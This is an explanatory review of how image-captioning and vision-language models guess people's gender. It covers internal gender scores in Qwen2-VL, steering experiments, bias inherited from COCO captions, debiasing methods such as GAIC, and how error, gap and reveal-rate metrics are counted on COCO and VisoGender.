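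A language model processes its input in successive layers, 28 of them in Qwen2-VL, and each layer updates the vector for every word and every image patch (an image token). LALS relies on a method from Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, for finding out what such a vector represents. They ran about three million captions through a language model and stored the vectors of the words. For a given image token, they then looked up the stored vectors that pointed in the most similar direction, as measured by cosine similarity:

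cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A patch showing a clock tower might be closest to the word "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower. Across 15 models, 68% of image tokens had at least one close neighbour that GPT-5 judged to be related to the picture. The other 32% had none, so a reading of any one token can be meaningless.

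LALS uses gendered words as the reference. The published list has 21 female terms, such as "woman", "she" and "wife", and 21 male ones. Each female term counts as +1 and each male term as −1. For an image token t at layer ℓ, the score is the average over the k nearest terms:

LALS(t, ℓ) = (1/k) Σ gᵢ, summed over the k nearest terms, where gᵢ is +1 or −1

Suppose k is 5 and the terms nearest to a patch of a nurse's sleeve are "woman", "she", "his", "lady" and "sister". The four female terms count as +1 each and the one male term as −1, so they add up to 3 and the score is 3/5 = 0.6. A score of +1 would mean that all the terms are female, −1 that all are male, and 0 that they balance. The study used k = 20.

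To score a whole picture, the researchers averaged the strongest 5% of its token scores, whether positive or negative. For a picture with 60 tokens, they would average three scores. If those were 0.6, 0.4 and −0.4, the picture would score 0.2.

The score needs controls because every token gets a set of gendered neighbours, even if it has nothing to do with gender. In ten scenes without people, the average score was 0.001. Adding a man or a woman to a kitchen scene produced scores of the matching gender where the person stood. When the team shuffled the labels "male" and "female" among the reference terms, 98% of the signal disappeared.

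A second method gave partial support. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal vectors of 200 images in which gender was visible, and it reached 97% accuracy at layer 4. Its estimates for the ambiguous figures correlated with LALS at 0.52, which leaves most of the variation in each measure unexplained by the other.

The word list is also limited to two poles, so a patch that the model associated with a non-binary person could only score as female, male or balanced. A balanced score could mean either that the model has strong associations in both directions or that it has none.

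### Pink hats and pink scrubs

The study comes closest to testing a single appearance cue in its colour experiment. The researchers took ambiguous pictures of construction workers and nurses, changed the colour of one item of clothing and kept everything else the same. They then computed LALS at layer 8 of Qwen2-VL.

A pink hat roughly halved the male signal for construction workers, who still scored as male overall. Nurses in pink scrubs had more than twice the female signal of nurses in blue scrubs. Across seven scrub colours, the female signal tended to be higher for colours that people tend to consider more feminine.

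These changes are in an internal score, and the study reports no matching change in the words the model wrote. The score may also reflect the garment more than the wearer. Pink cloth could be closer to "girl" than to "boy" in the model's vectors because "pink" and "girl" often appear together in captions, even if the model doesn't treat the wearer as a woman. Testing a pink hat lying on a table would help to separate these explanations. If it scored as strongly female as the hat on a worker's head, the score would be measuring an association with pink. Either way, the parts of the model that later choose the word have access to this information, so colour could influence a caption.

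### What happens between the picture and the answer

For some occupations, the internal score conflicted with the forced-choice answer. Marin-Llobet and colleagues tracked the score across the layers of all four models and found three patterns.

Firefighters and construction workers scored as male from the early layers to the last, and the models answered "male". Nurses and makeup artists scored as female throughout, peaking about three quarters of the way through the network, and the pooled answers were mostly "female". Florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers scored as female in the middle layers, but the score then fell sharply, in several cases into the male range, and the models mostly answered "male". No occupation scored as male in the middle layers and then got mostly "female" answers.

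The researchers interpret this as a one-sided filter, in which male associations pass through the network while late layers suppress female ones. The pattern was mildest in LLaVA, where female scores shrank towards zero without crossing it. It also appeared, more weakly, in Qwen2-VL before instruction tuning, so the tuning seems to have strengthened the pattern without creating it.

The filter may not explain the answers. The model computes its next word at the last position in the text, which gathers information from the image tokens layer by layer. Nothing uses the image tokens after the final layer, so a collapse in their score there can't change the answer, and a collapse shortly before it has few layers left in which to do so. The score could be falling because the information in the image tokens has already been used.

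For comparison, Marin-Llobet and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL only the name of an occupation, and the female association of "nurse", "florist" and "librarian" grew stronger towards the last layers. They conclude that the collapse comes from the visual side. But word tokens and image tokens have different roles in the late layers, where the model uses a word's vector to predict the text that follows it, so the contrast need not reflect a difference in how the model treats gender. The team leaves open which components would do the filtering and has not tested how much the curves depend on the LatentLens step.

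### Removing and adding the female signal

Stronger evidence that the middle layers matter comes from changing them. The researchers first computed a gender direction d, a vector of length 1 that points from the average male word to the average female word. At layer 16 of Qwen2-VL, they then removed that direction from every image token h:

h′ = h − (h · d) d

If h were (3, 4) and d were (1, 0), the product h · d would be 3 and the result would be (0, 4). This removes the component of h along the gender direction and leaves the rest unchanged.

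They did this for 20 pictures per occupation and repeated the forced-choice question. "Female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses, from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, from 45% to 30% for pilots and from 50% to 40% for librarians. They stayed at zero for firefighters. The drop for nurses is from 13 pictures to 6, but the drop for librarians is only from 10 to 8, which could easily be chance.

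In the opposite experiment, the team added a female direction, this time computed from images of visibly female and visibly male people. They tested it on 30 pictures for each of three occupations that scored as female internally but mostly got "male" answers. As they added more of the direction, Qwen2-VL's share of "female" answers rose from about 22% to 100%, and LLaVA's reached about 97%. Adding a random vector of the same size changed the answers by only a few points, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance to the model. The study reports this control for adding a direction but not for removing one.

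The same addition in late layers had no effect, which fits the idea that the model has already extracted the information it uses from the image tokens by then. However, vectors are several times longer in the late layers, as Marin-Llobet and colleagues point out, so the same addition makes a smaller relative difference.

The removal experiment also suggests that the model defaults to "male" when it has less evidence of gender. With gender information removed, its answers for nurses went well past an even split, to 70% "male".

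### How a default to "man" leaves room for "woman"

These results can be consistent with the evidence on hair and makeup. A model that answers "male" even for hairdressers can still call a long-haired man a woman, because the default and the cue can combine in the same way as the starting odds and the evidence in the earlier example of long hair.

Suppose that a model with no visible cues favours "man" over "woman" by 6 to 1, so that the odds of "woman" are 1 to 6 (all the numbers here are invented). If pink scrubs triple those odds, they become 3 to 6, and the model still writes "man". If long hair multiplies them by 14, they become 14 to 6, and it writes "woman". In logarithms, the model adds up

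log(p_woman / p_man) = b + c₁ + c₂ + …

where b is the default, here log(1/6), and each c is the contribution of one cue. The word changes only when the sum passes zero. A cue can therefore have a real effect inside the model without changing the caption.

This also suggests a simpler explanation for the florists and hairdressers than active suppression. A LALS of zero means that the nearest female and male words balance, but the answer need not switch from "male" to "female" at that point. If it switches only at a clearly female score, pictures with weakly female scores will get the answer "male" and no picture with a male score will get "female", which matches the pattern in the study. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also suggest that the models default to "male" for workers, though they combine this explanation with the filter.

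People have a similar default. Brielmann, Gaetano and Stolarova (2015), in *Man, You Might Look Like a Woman*, showed 228 students drawings of adults with short hair, loose trousers and T-shirts. The students could answer "male", "female" or "I don't know", so they didn't have to pick a gender, but they mostly chose "male" and used "I don't know" for only 6 to 8% of the drawings. The lead of "male" over "female" shrank by 32 percentage points when the same figure appeared next to a child, and by 39 when the adult was helping the child, but "male" stayed ahead in both cases. The short hair on every figure probably strengthened this default.

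People also default to male when an image contains very little information. Gaetano, van der Zwan and colleagues (2016), in *Converging Evidence of Ubiquitous Male Bias in Human Sex Perception*, found this bias with pictures of hands. In *Gender perception of pareidolia faces in emergency department patients*, patients saw illusory faces, the kind people see in everyday objects. When patients gave these faces a gender, it was male over 80% of the time. One explanation the paper offers is that such faces lack features like long hair or eyelashes, which people use to recognise a woman.

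On this view, a person is labelled male unless there is positive evidence that they are female. Gandolfo and Downing (2022), in *Asymmetric visual representation of sex from facial appearance*, tested whether the asymmetry begins in perception. Their participants found a woman's face among men's faces faster than the reverse, with each additional face on the screen adding 147 milliseconds to the search rather than 157. Gandolfo and Downing infer that people perceive a female face as the male default plus something extra. The difference is small, and the study concerns human vision, so it is at most an analogy for a model trained on human captions.

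Language has a comparable asymmetry, which models could learn from their training text. Linguists call a form "marked" when it adds something to the ordinary form, as "lioness" does to "lion". In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) had CLIP match images of faces to either "a photo of a person" or a label that stated a gender. CLIP matched 26.7% of the men's faces and 15.2% of the women's to "person", so it gave women a gender label more often than men, even though the faces were visible.

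But not all models default to male. Sathe, Jain and Sitaram (2024), in *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Gender Bias in Vision-Language Models*, generated 1,120 pictures of humanoid robots doing human jobs and removed any with signs of gender, such as long hair. They asked several models for the robot's gender and offered "no preference" as an option. An early version of LLaVA mostly answered "male", but BakLLaVA, a similar model built on a different language model, mostly answered "female".

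The two language models leaned the same way when given only a written description of the activity, so they may have supplied the default. But the language model's family can't always determine the lean, because the LLaVA-1.6 that Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested leaned strongly male, even though it and BakLLaVA both use language models from the Mistral family. The pictures and prompts also differed.

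The wording of the question had a large effect in the robot study. GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, gave the neutral answer for 91% of the robots when asked directly, but for only 12% when asked to choose Brad Pitt, Angelina Jolie or no preference for a film role. Google's Gemini fell from 74% neutral to zero, and LLaVA's overall lean changed from male to female. These results show that a model's default depends on the prompt as well as the model. They don't show that the neutral answers hid a gender preference, because casting a film is a different task from describing a picture.

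For models that do lean male, the default affects long-haired men and short-haired women differently. For the man on the pier, it favours the right word, so the caption goes wrong only if his hair outweighs it. If a short-haired woman stood there in the same grey raincoat, her hair and the default would both favour "man".

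## Scenes, objects and the captions models learn from

In one COCO training photograph, someone sits by the water under a red umbrella. Three of the five workers who captioned it wrote "woman" and two wrote "person", although Bhargava considers the person's gender impossible to tell from the picture. A captioning model trained on examples like this one learns to guess gender in the same situations, and learns which objects and scenes go with which guess.

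### Guesses in the training captions

Bhargava found many captions in COCO that state a person's gender when the image doesn't show it. Three of five workers wrote "man" for a surfer in rough water, as did three of five for a blurred motorcyclist doing a wheelie. Her impression is that workers guess "man" more often than "woman", but she couldn't count the guesses because that would mean finding every image in which the gender can't be seen.

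Training can turn a common guess into one the model always makes. If 60% of the captions for similar images of surfers use "man" and 40% use "person", the model learns roughly those probabilities, and with greedy decoding it then writes "man" for every such surfer.

Workers who guess a person's gender when writing captions sometimes disagree. Bhargava looked at training images for which all five captions describe a single person, and found 615 where at least one worker used a male word and at least one used a female word. Four workers used a female word and one a male word for 77 of these images, and the reverse happened for 47. By comparison, at least four workers used a female word and none used a male word for 4,357 images, and the reverse happened for 8,257. A lone worker contradicted the other four about 1.7% of the time when they called the person female, but only 0.6% of the time when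 they called the person male. Bhargava concludes that workers mistake women for men more often than men for women, which is plausible if the majority was usually right. In one photograph that she considers clear, a woman walks along a beach with a surfboard and a dog, and two of the five workers called her a man.

Unanimous guesses are harder to find. If all five workers guess "man" for a motorcyclist in a helmet, the captions look the same as they would if the workers had seen the rider's face.

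Workers also used neutral words unevenly. When four captions agreed on a gender and the fifth did not contradict them, the fifth was neutral for 39% of the images of men and 31% of the images of women. Words for athletes may explain part of this difference. *Run Like a Girl!* (Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda, 2023) analysed the names people gave to someone playing a sport in a photograph. Names such as "surfer" or "tennis player" made up 46% of the names for men and boys but 35% of those for women and girls; the rest were "man", "woman", "boy" or "girl". A model trained on these names showed a similar difference. Women and girls were also 30% of the people playing sports in the photographs, compared with about 44% of US college athletes, so a model has fewer examples of them to learn from.

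### Bias amplification

A model can link an object to one gender even more strongly than its training data do, which researchers call bias amplification. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measure it with a bias score. For an object o and a gender g, the score is the share of gendered images with that object in which the person has that gender:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / (c(o, woman) + c(o, man))

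Here c counts the images that contain both. Suppose women appear in 70% of the training images with umbrellas, and the model's captions mention a woman for 85% of similar new images. The amplification is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15.

A model can produce this result just by guessing the more common gender whenever the person is hard to see. For example, 100 new photographs with umbrellas might show 70 women and 30 men. If the model recognises half the people of each gender, it might write "woman" for everyone else because of the umbrella. It would then write "woman" for the 35 women it recognised and the 50 people it did not, 85 in total, and all 15 of its errors would be on men.

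Zhao and colleagues tested models that label an image with objects and a gender, rather than captioning models. On COCO, the average amplification was 0.036 over 66 types of object, and 0.081 for those with a training score above 0.7. In another dataset, men were 33% of the people cooking in the training images but 16% in the model's predictions. Bhargava found a similar effect on wording in a captioning model. About half of the training captions that mention both a man and a woman join them in a phrase such as "a man and a woman". The model used such a phrase in 89 of 95 captions, so it rarely described the two people as doing different things.

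Amplification can be zero even when a model misstates many people's gender. If the model called 15 of the 70 women "man" and 15 of the 30 men "woman", its captions would still mention women in 70% of cases, despite 30 errors. The measure also doesn't detect guesses already in the training captions. If workers wrote "woman" because of the umbrella, their guesses are part of the 70%.

### Testing captioning models on balanced scenes

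Ordinary test images make it hard to notice when a model relies on the scene, because they have the same imbalances as the training images. In COCO, 90% of surfboard images show only men, so a model that writes "man" for everyone with a surfboard is usually right. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2021) rearranged COCO into two benchmarks, COCO-GB V1 and V2, to expose this reliance on the scene.

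COCO-GB uses only images of one person and takes its perceived gender labels from the captions. An image was labeled as showing a woman if at least one caption used a female word and none used a male word, and the reverse for men. Human evaluators checked 400 images and agreed with 92% of the "women" labels and 95% of the "men" labels. Most of the other images were too unclear to tell, and the caption writers had apparently guessed, so some of these guesses remain in the labels that COCO-GB uses as the right answers.

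For V1, Tang and colleagues selected 500 images of women and 500 of men from a standard test set so that each type of object appeared about equally often with both. This lowered the average share of men across objects from 65% to 52%. V2 moves many images that reverse the usual pairings, such as women with skateboards, into the test set, leaving fewer for training.

On average, the models stated the wrong gender for 7.7% of the people in the ordinary test set and 12.1% of those in V1. The table shows the V1 results for seven captioning models published between 2015 and 2018:

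| Model | How it uses the image | Women: wrong | Women: neutral | Men: wrong | Men: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | Whole image | 14.8% | 24.7% | 10.3% | 25.4% |
| LRCN | Whole image | 16.8% | 21.6% | 11.2% | 24.0% |
| Att | Attention | 25.1% | 22.7% | 4.4% | 32.9% |
| AdapAtt | Attention | 26.8% | 27.4% | 3.8% | 20.5% |
| Att2in | Attention | 16.3% | 22.1% | 6.5% | 23.3% |
| TopDown | Attention and object detector | 9.0% | 25.5% | 7.4% | 29.0% |
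| NBT | Object detector | 9.3% | 18.3% | 4.3% | 18.0% |

All seven models made more mistakes on women than on men. One would expect this if the models rely on objects, because about 90% of the object types appear more often with men in the training data. In V1, women appear with those objects as often as men do.

An attention mechanism lets a model give more weight to some regions of the image when it chooses each word. Tang and colleagues suggest that it also makes models more likely to pick up misleading context, since the three models with attention but no detector had an average error rate of 22.6% for women, against 15.8% for the two without attention. But the evidence is weak, because Att2in, which uses attention, did about as well as LRCN, which doesn't. The two models with an object detector, which locates people and things before the model writes the caption, had the lowest error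 rates for women.

Further training to imitate human captions often made the errors worse. Tang and colleagues also tested versions of four models optimised for CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption matches those written by people. In three of them, errors on women rose by an average of 5.1 percentage points. In the fourth, LRCN, errors on women fell from 16.8% to 11.3%, but errors on men rose from 11.2% to 15.5%. One possible reason is that models trained to match human captions also learn to repeat the guesses people made when writing them. CIDEr is also a poor check on gender, because one wrong word barely changes the score of an otherwise accurate caption. AdapAtt had a competitive score even though it described more than a quarter of the women as men.

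### Guiding attention towards the person

Tang and colleagues then modified Att to focus its attention on the right part of the image when choosing a gendered word. Their version, GAIC (Guided Attention Image Captioning), processes each training image twice. The first time, it writes a caption and records which regions received the most attention for the gendered word. It then hides those regions and is trained to caption the image again with a neutral word such as "person".

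Suppose the caption is "a man riding a skateboard". If the model paid attention to the man, the skateboard is still visible in the second image, and "a person riding a skateboard" remains easy to write. If it paid attention to the skateboard, the skateboard is now hidden and the second caption is likely to be wrong. Training penalises this:

total loss = caption loss + 0.1 × loss on the second caption

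The second caption also trains the model to write "person" when evidence of gender is missing. A variant called GAIC-es adds outlines of the people in 10% of the training images and penalises attention outside them.

| | V1: women wrong | V1: men wrong | V2: women wrong | V2: men wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Att | 25.1% | 4.4% | 28.3% | 4.9% |
| GAIC | 16.9% | 4.2% | 18.0% | 10.7% |
| GAIC-es | 13.1% | 4.0% | 15.2% | 8.1% |

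On V1, GAIC-es nearly halved the errors on women without using "person" for them more often, and caption quality hardly changed. On V2, errors on women also fell, but errors on men rose, and with GAIC they more than doubled. Tang and colleagues describe the outcomes for women and men as fairer because they are more alike. On V2, they are more alike partly because errors on men increased, although the average error rate still fell.

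Simpler remedies worked less well. Extra training on equal numbers of women and men lowered Att's error rate on women, but only to 24.3%, probably because each object still appeared mostly with one gender. Weighting mistakes on gendered words ten times as heavily raised the share of correct answers but almost eliminated neutral captions and increased errors for both genders.

It is less clear that GAIC works by directing attention to the person. The share of attention on the person rose from 23% in Att to 26% in GAIC and 30% in GAIC-es, so most of it still fell elsewhere. Attention to the person would also not be enough to identify the man on the pier as a man, since the visible cues there are long hair and a raincoat.

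### What remains when the person is hidden

The errors in COCO-GB probably come mainly from the image rather than from the words already in the caption. Tang and colleagues point out that the gendered word is usually second in a caption, after "a" or "the", which give no hint of gender. *Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024) supports this, reporting that the image-processing part of a vision-language model tested on COCO contributed more to the model's links between gender and objects than the text-processing part did.

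In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022), Meister, Zhao and colleagues investigated which parts of an image contain information about gender. They covered different parts of COCO photographs and trained a new classifier on each version to predict the gender label. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random image labelled female a higher "female" score than a random image labelled male. Guessing would give 50%.

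| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 93.4% |
| Person without the background | 92.7% |
| Background, with the person covered exactly along the outline | 79.6% |
| List of the objects in the image | 75.4% |
| Outline of the person, filled in with white | 74.8% |
| Background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| Positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| Rectangle showing only the person's size and position | 58.0% |
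| Average colour of the image | 58.0% |

The classifier did almost as well with the background removed, losing less than one percentage point. But it also did far better than chance when a rectangle completely hid the person. Even the average colour helped a little, probably because many of the men were on grassy sports fields while many of the women were close to the camera.

These results show what information about gender is available in an image. They don't show what a captioning model uses when it sees the whole picture, because each classifier had to rely on whatever was left. The labels also came from captions, so a classifier that sees only the background may partly be predicting the workers' guesses. If workers write "man" for surfers whose faces aren't visible, a classifier will seem to predict gender from the sea even if half of those surfers are women. Meister and colleagues found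 a weaker effect on OpenImages, whose gender labels don't come from captions, with an AUC of 63.1% when a rectangle covered the person.

### Why appearance and context overlap

A necktie is part of a person's appearance, but COCO lists it as an object, like a skateboard. Meister and colleagues found that ties and skateboards were among the objects most useful for predicting "male", and handbags and hair dryers among the most useful for "female". Tang and colleagues describe Att calling a woman a man because of a tie, which they count as context. Here, a tie counts as an appearance cue if she is wearing it and a context cue if it is hanging on a chair.

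Hiding the person doesn't fully separate the person from the scene either. When the cover follows the outline exactly, its shape can still reveal long hair or a skirt. This is probably one reason the AUC was about nine points higher with an exact cover than with a rectangle, although the rectangle also hides more of the background. Other features belong to both the person and the scene. People labelled female filled 18% of the image on average and those labelled male 13%, and this share depends on where the photographer stood. A wetsuit is clothing, but it also suggests surfing, and it can hide other signs of the wearer's gender.

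The separation is no clearer inside a model, because its encoder mixes information from across the picture into every patch. Meister and colleagues also examined an existing method that learns to erase whatever reveals gender from an image, and found that 77% of the pixels it erased were in the background. They argue that a gender classifier's output may describe "the gender expression of the person most likely to be holding an umbrella".

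### Do newer models still rely on the scene?

In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) tested 13 captioning models, from early ones such as *Show and Tell* to LLaVA. They distinguished between a model adding a suit to a caption because it has already written "man" and writing "man" because it detects a suit in the image.

To measure the effect of objects on gender, they removed the object words from the captions and trained another model to guess the object from the remaining text. If "a woman with a ..." makes "handbag" easier to guess, the captions link the two. After adjusting for how common each gender and object was, they compared the strength of this link in the model's captions (M) with its strength in human captions (H):

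score = (M − H) / (M + H)

A score of 0.10 means the link between objects and gender is about 22% stronger in the model's captions than in the human captions, since 1.10 divided by 0.90 is 1.22. Eight of the 13 models had positive scores, including 0.27 for *Show and Tell* and 0.10 for BLIP, a model from 2022. LLaVA scored −0.07, so the link was weaker in its captions than in the human ones. A model that writes "person" more often could also score lower, so LLaVA wasn't necessarily better at recognising women and men.

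When Nair and colleagues then covered more and more of the people in the photographs, BLIP's score rose from 0.10 to 0.33, making the link about twice as strong as in human captions. In heat maps made with the people fully visible, 67% of the evidence for BLIP's gendered words still fell outside the person. People usually fill less than a fifth of a COCO image, though, so the third that fell on them is more than their share of the area.

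Current models seem to rely mostly on the person when the view is clear. In the kitchen scene that Marin-Llobet and colleagues used to check their score, the gender signal inside Qwen2-VL was on the person. The same was true on a construction site, and when a man and a woman stood in the kitchen together, the signal on each person matched their gender. When the researchers prompted the model to list visual cues before labelling ambiguous figures, its answers included both clothing and context. For a construction worker labelled male, it listed the high-visibility jacket and the drill. It described a flower shop as typically associated with women but still labelled the florist male. The reasons a model gives may not be what determined its answer.

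Xiang and colleagues found small error differences on COCO, which also suggests that the scene matters less than it used to. Their test set had equal numbers of men and women but, unlike COCO-GB, did not balance the objects around them, so it could still miss some reliance on the scene.

Xiang and colleagues also found that example captions can influence a model after training. They put up to eight captioned pictures in the prompt before the test picture. When all the examples showed men, models tended to make more mistakes on women, and the reverse happened with examples of women. The effect was small in COCO captions but could be very large when a model had to choose between "his" and "her" for a worker pictured with another person. Qwen-VL, a model from 2023, chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of the women after eight examples of men and 9.7% after eight examples of women.

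## How wrong gender is counted across datasets

Xiang and colleagues report that the vision-language model MiniCPM-o made almost as many gender errors on men as on women when it captioned photographs of single people. They also report that when it had to choose between "his" and "her" for a worker pictured with someone else, it was wrong about 46% of the women and 1% of the men. The two results differ partly because the tests use different images, require the model to write different things and treat a word like "person" differently in scoring.

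### From a caption to a score

In most studies of captions, researchers choose images that each show one person and have a perceived gender label, have the model caption them, search the captions for gendered words and compare the result with the label.

Xiang and colleagues used 2,130 COCO photographs, half labelled male and half female. They kept a photograph only if COCO's annotations marked exactly one person in it, its human captions used words of only one gender, and that gender matched a separate label from human annotators. These conditions make the labels more reliable, but they also remove many people whose gender is hard to see. The workers' captions for the man on the pier in the earlier example used both "woman" and "man", so his photograph would be excluded. A low error rate on the remaining photographs is therefore weak evidence about people like him.

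The researchers prompted each model with "Describe the image in one sentence" and searched the captions for 31 male words and 28 female ones, from "man" and "woman" to "groom" and "bride". A caption counts as an error if its only gendered words are of the wrong gender. Since each photograph shows one person, a caption with both male and female words is also an error. A caption with no gendered word counts as correct.

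### Where word lists fail

The search has to compare whole words, because otherwise it would find "man" in "woman" and "he" in "the". But it misses gendered words that aren't on the list, and it finds listed words that don't describe the person. Here is how the list would score some invented captions for a photograph of one woman:

| Caption | Listed words | Score | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A businesswoman at a desk | none | correct, no gender stated | The caption does state a gender |
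| Emma riding a horse | none | correct, no gender stated | The name suggests a woman |
| A person with a boyish haircut | none | correct, no gender stated | "Boyish" hints at a gender |
| A woman holding a photo of her son | woman, her, son | error | The caption is right |
| A waiter carrying two plates | waiter | error | Some people use "waiter" for women too |

Searching for parts of words would catch "businesswoman", but it would also count "a woman with a boyish haircut" as an error. Even matching only whole words counts "a man lying on a queen bed" as an error for a photograph of a man, because "queen" is on the female list.

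The wording of training captions can also lead to miscounts. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), Garcia, Hirota and colleagues studied Google's Conceptual Captions, a collection of about 3.3 million web images with captions. Its makers replaced names with general terms, so that "Harrison Ford" became "actor". A model trained on these captions might use "actor" as a gender-neutral term for a woman, but a word list that treats "actor" as male would count this as an error.

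Word lists work even less well for pictures of several people. A perfect caption of a man and a woman contains both male and female words, which the rule for single people would count as an error. A rule that accepts both would miss mix-ups like the one in the earlier motorcycle caption. Garcia and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using a group picture only if everyone labelled in it has the same gender label.

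### Error rates, gaps and reveal rates

For each image i, let eᵢ be 1 if the caption counts as an error and 0 if it doesn't. Let rᵢ be 1 if the caption states a gender at all and 0 otherwise. For a group g with N images, such as all images labelled female, the error rate and the reveal rate are the averages of these numbers:

ER(g) = (1/N) Σ eᵢ

RR(g) = (1/N) Σ rᵢ

The error rate gap is the difference between the two groups:

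gap = ER(male) − ER(female)

A negative gap means the model makes more errors on women, and a positive gap means it makes more on men. An inaccurate model can still have a gap of zero, for example if it is wrong about 40% of each group.

Suppose that a model captions photographs of 100 women and writes "woman" for 60, "man" for 10 and "person" for 30. Its error rate is 10/100 = 10% and its reveal rate is 70%. Among the 70 captions that state a gender, however, 10 are wrong, which is 14.3%. If neutral captions count as correct, the three figures are related:

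error rate over all captions = reveal rate × error rate among gendered captions

Here, 70% of captions are gendered and 14.3% of those are wrong, so the error rate over all captions is 10%. A model could halve this rate by replacing a random half of its gendered captions with neutral ones, without getting any better at recognising gender.

The scoring rule can even change which group seems worse off. Suppose that the same model also captions photographs of 100 men:

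| | Right gender | Wrong gender | Neutral | Error rate, all captions | Error rate, gendered captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women | 60 | 10 | 30 | 10% | 14.3% |
| 100 men | 36 | 9 | 55 | 9% | 20% |

Across all captions, the gap is −1 point, so the model does slightly worse on women. Across gendered captions, it is +5.7 points, so the model does worse on men. The first figure is more useful for estimating how often captions misstate a person's gender, and the second for deciding how far to trust a caption that says "man" or "woman". Neither figure counts a neutral caption, such as one that says "person", as a failure, even though it leaves out the person's gender. If they did, the failure rates would be 40% for women and 64% for men.

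### Six models on COCO

Xiang and colleagues tested six openly available models from 2023 to 2025, which are older and smaller than the leading systems of late 2026. The results below are "zero-shot", which means that the prompt contained no example captions. The numbers of errors follow from the published percentages, with 1,065 photographs per gender:

| Model | Errors on men | Errors on women | Error rate | Gap (points) |
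|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 1 | 11 | 0.56% | −0.94 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 5 | 6 | 0.52% | −0.09 |
| Idefics3 | 1 | 19 | 0.94% | −1.69 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0 | 1 | 0.05% | −0.09 |
| InternVL3.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.19% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-VL | 3 | 1 | 0.19% | +0.19 |

Each of the six models misstated the gender of less than 1% of the people. Idefics3 and Qwen-VL made clearly more errors on women than on men, with splits of 19 to 1 and 11 to 1 that chance would rarely produce. The gaps for the other four models come from at most two photographs each, so a couple of captions that the word list scored wrongly could reverse them.

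The same caution applies to a second captioning test, which used 238 photographs from the Densely Captioned Images (DCI) dataset. Xiang and colleagues point out that the gap changed direction between COCO and DCI for Qwen-VL, MiniCPM-o and Qwen3-VL. But DCI has only 119 photographs per gender, so one photograph changes the gap by 0.84 points, which is the size of each of these three models' gaps on DCI. The reversals are therefore weak evidence that the models treat the two datasets differently.

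The reveal rates show how much the low error rates depend on neutral captions. In this table, the last column is the overall error rate divided by the overall reveal rate:

| Model | Reveal rate, men | Reveal rate, women | Error rate, all captions | Error rate, gendered captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 89% | 94% | 0.52% | 0.56% |
| Qwen3-VL | 72% | 83% | 0.19% | 0.24% |
| Idefics3 | 65% | 82% | 0.94% | 1.28% |
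| InternVL3.5 | 49% | 60% | 0.19% | 0.34% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 23% | 19% | 0.05% | 0.22% |

Qwen3-VL's error rate over all captions is about four times that of Phi-3.5-vision, but their error rates over gendered captions are nearly equal. Phi-3.5-vision made fewer errors mainly because it wrote gender-neutral captions for almost four in five people.

Even the last column isn't a completely fair comparison. A model that rarely states a gender may do so only when the person's gender is easy to recognise, while a model that usually states one also does so in harder cases. A fair comparison would need to use only photographs for which both models stated a gender.

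Four of the five models wrote neutral captions more often for men than for women, as the human caption writers did in COCO. Counting neutral captions as correct therefore raises men's scores more than women's. For Idefics3, the gap grows from −1.69 points over all captions to about −2.04 when only gendered captions are counted.

How often a model states a gender also varies with the images. With the same instruction, InternVL3.5 stated a gender in 55% of its COCO captions but only 18% of its DCI captions. For Idefics3, the shares were 73% and 32%.

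### Choosing between "his" and "her"

VisoGender, the benchmark by Hall and colleagues, does not allow for neutral answers. It covers 23 occupations with 30 photographs each, 690 in all. Ten of the 30 show one person, who appears masculine in five and feminine in five. The other 20 show the worker with a second person, such as a doctor with a patient, with five photographs for each combination of genders.

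Hall and colleagues test a captioning model by giving it a photograph and the beginning of a sentence, such as "The doctor and", and comparing the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word. The full sentence would be "The doctor and her stethoscope" for a picture of one person, or "The doctor and her patient" for a picture of two. If the model gives "her" a probability of 0.03 and "his" 0.02, they count its answer as "her", even if "the" has a probability of 0.40. They chose this method because earlier research had found it more reliable than judging freely written text.

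Their main measure is resolution accuracy, calculated separately for each gender and occupation:

RA = correct pronouns / all pronouns for that gender and occupation

The error rate is 1 − RA. Each occupation has only five one-person photographs per gender, so a single photograph changes the result for an occupation by 20 points. The averages over all occupations are therefore more informative.

In the two-person photographs, the model must work out which person is the worker as well as that person's gender. If both people have the same gender, confusing them doesn't change the answer. If a female doctor is treating a male patient, a model that confuses them will answer "his" for the doctor, even if it has recognised both people's genders. Hall and colleagues found that the models of 2023 did little better than guessing on these mixed-gender pairs.

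Xiang and colleagues reserved some of the photographs as examples and tested the six models on 138 one-person and 256 two-person photographs. The gaps are again in percentage points:

| Model | One person: error rate | One person: gap | Two people: error rate | Two people: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 1.45% | −2.90 | 15.62% | −8.89 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 13.77% | −27.54 | 23.83% | −45.36 |
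| Idefics3 | 0.72% | −1.45 | 16.02% | −8.10 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 6.52% | +13.04 | 23.83% | +35.91 |
| InternVL3.5 | 5.07% | −4.35 | 17.58% | −3.36 |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.45% | +2.90 | 16.41% | +3.64 |

In pictures of two people, the gaps between the error rates for women and men range from −45.36 to +35.91 points, compared with −1.69 to +0.19 for COCO captions. MiniCPM-o and Phi-3.5-vision had the same overall error rate, but MiniCPM-o was wrong mostly about women and Phi-3.5-vision mostly about men. With roughly 130 photographs per gender, chance can produce a gap of up to about nine points, so the other four models' gaps are much less certain.

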